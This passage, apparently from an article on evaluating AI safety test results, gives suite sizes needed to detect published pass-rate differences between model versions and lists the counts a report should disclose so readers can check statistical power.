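| Fable 5 and Opus 5, on claude.ai | 99.54% and 98.54% | about 1,490 |
| Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, benign requests accepted | 99.95% and 99.77% | about 6,800 |
| Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, on claude.ai | 99.54% and 99.53% | about 7.3 million |

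These numbers assume separate, independent cases and a perfect grader. They show how large a new test would have to be to detect a true difference of the published size, not whether the published difference is significant. Even a modest suite could detect the drop for GPT-5.5, so the main question there is what the test measures. No suite that a developer could realistically run would distinguish the two Fable models. For the rows in between, the strength of the evidence depends on the number of cases.

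### What a report needs to state

Kaur's reporting template has 22 fields, some of which, such as how often an attack succeeds against a safe model, are hard to estimate. A reader who only wants to repeat the power calculation needs much less:

- the number of distinct cases, and how many templates or other groups they come from
- the number of runs per case, and the rule for combining them
- each version's failures as a whole number, counted in the same unit as the cases
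- the number of new and fixed failures, if both versions ran on the same cases
- whether the developer reran the old version with the same cases, settings and grader
- the grader's error rates, and how many human-labelled responses they come from
- the confidence level and method behind any error bar

These items don't reveal any prompts, so a developer can publish them and still keep the suite out of training data. For example, a developer could write: "Versions A and B each ran once on the same 1,000 cases, all from different templates. A failed 10 and B failed 20, with 15 new failures and 5 fixed ones. Two people checked every response." From those counts, a reader can calculate the exact p-value and find that, at 2% discordance, a suite of this size has only about 60% power to detect a one-point fall in the pass rate.
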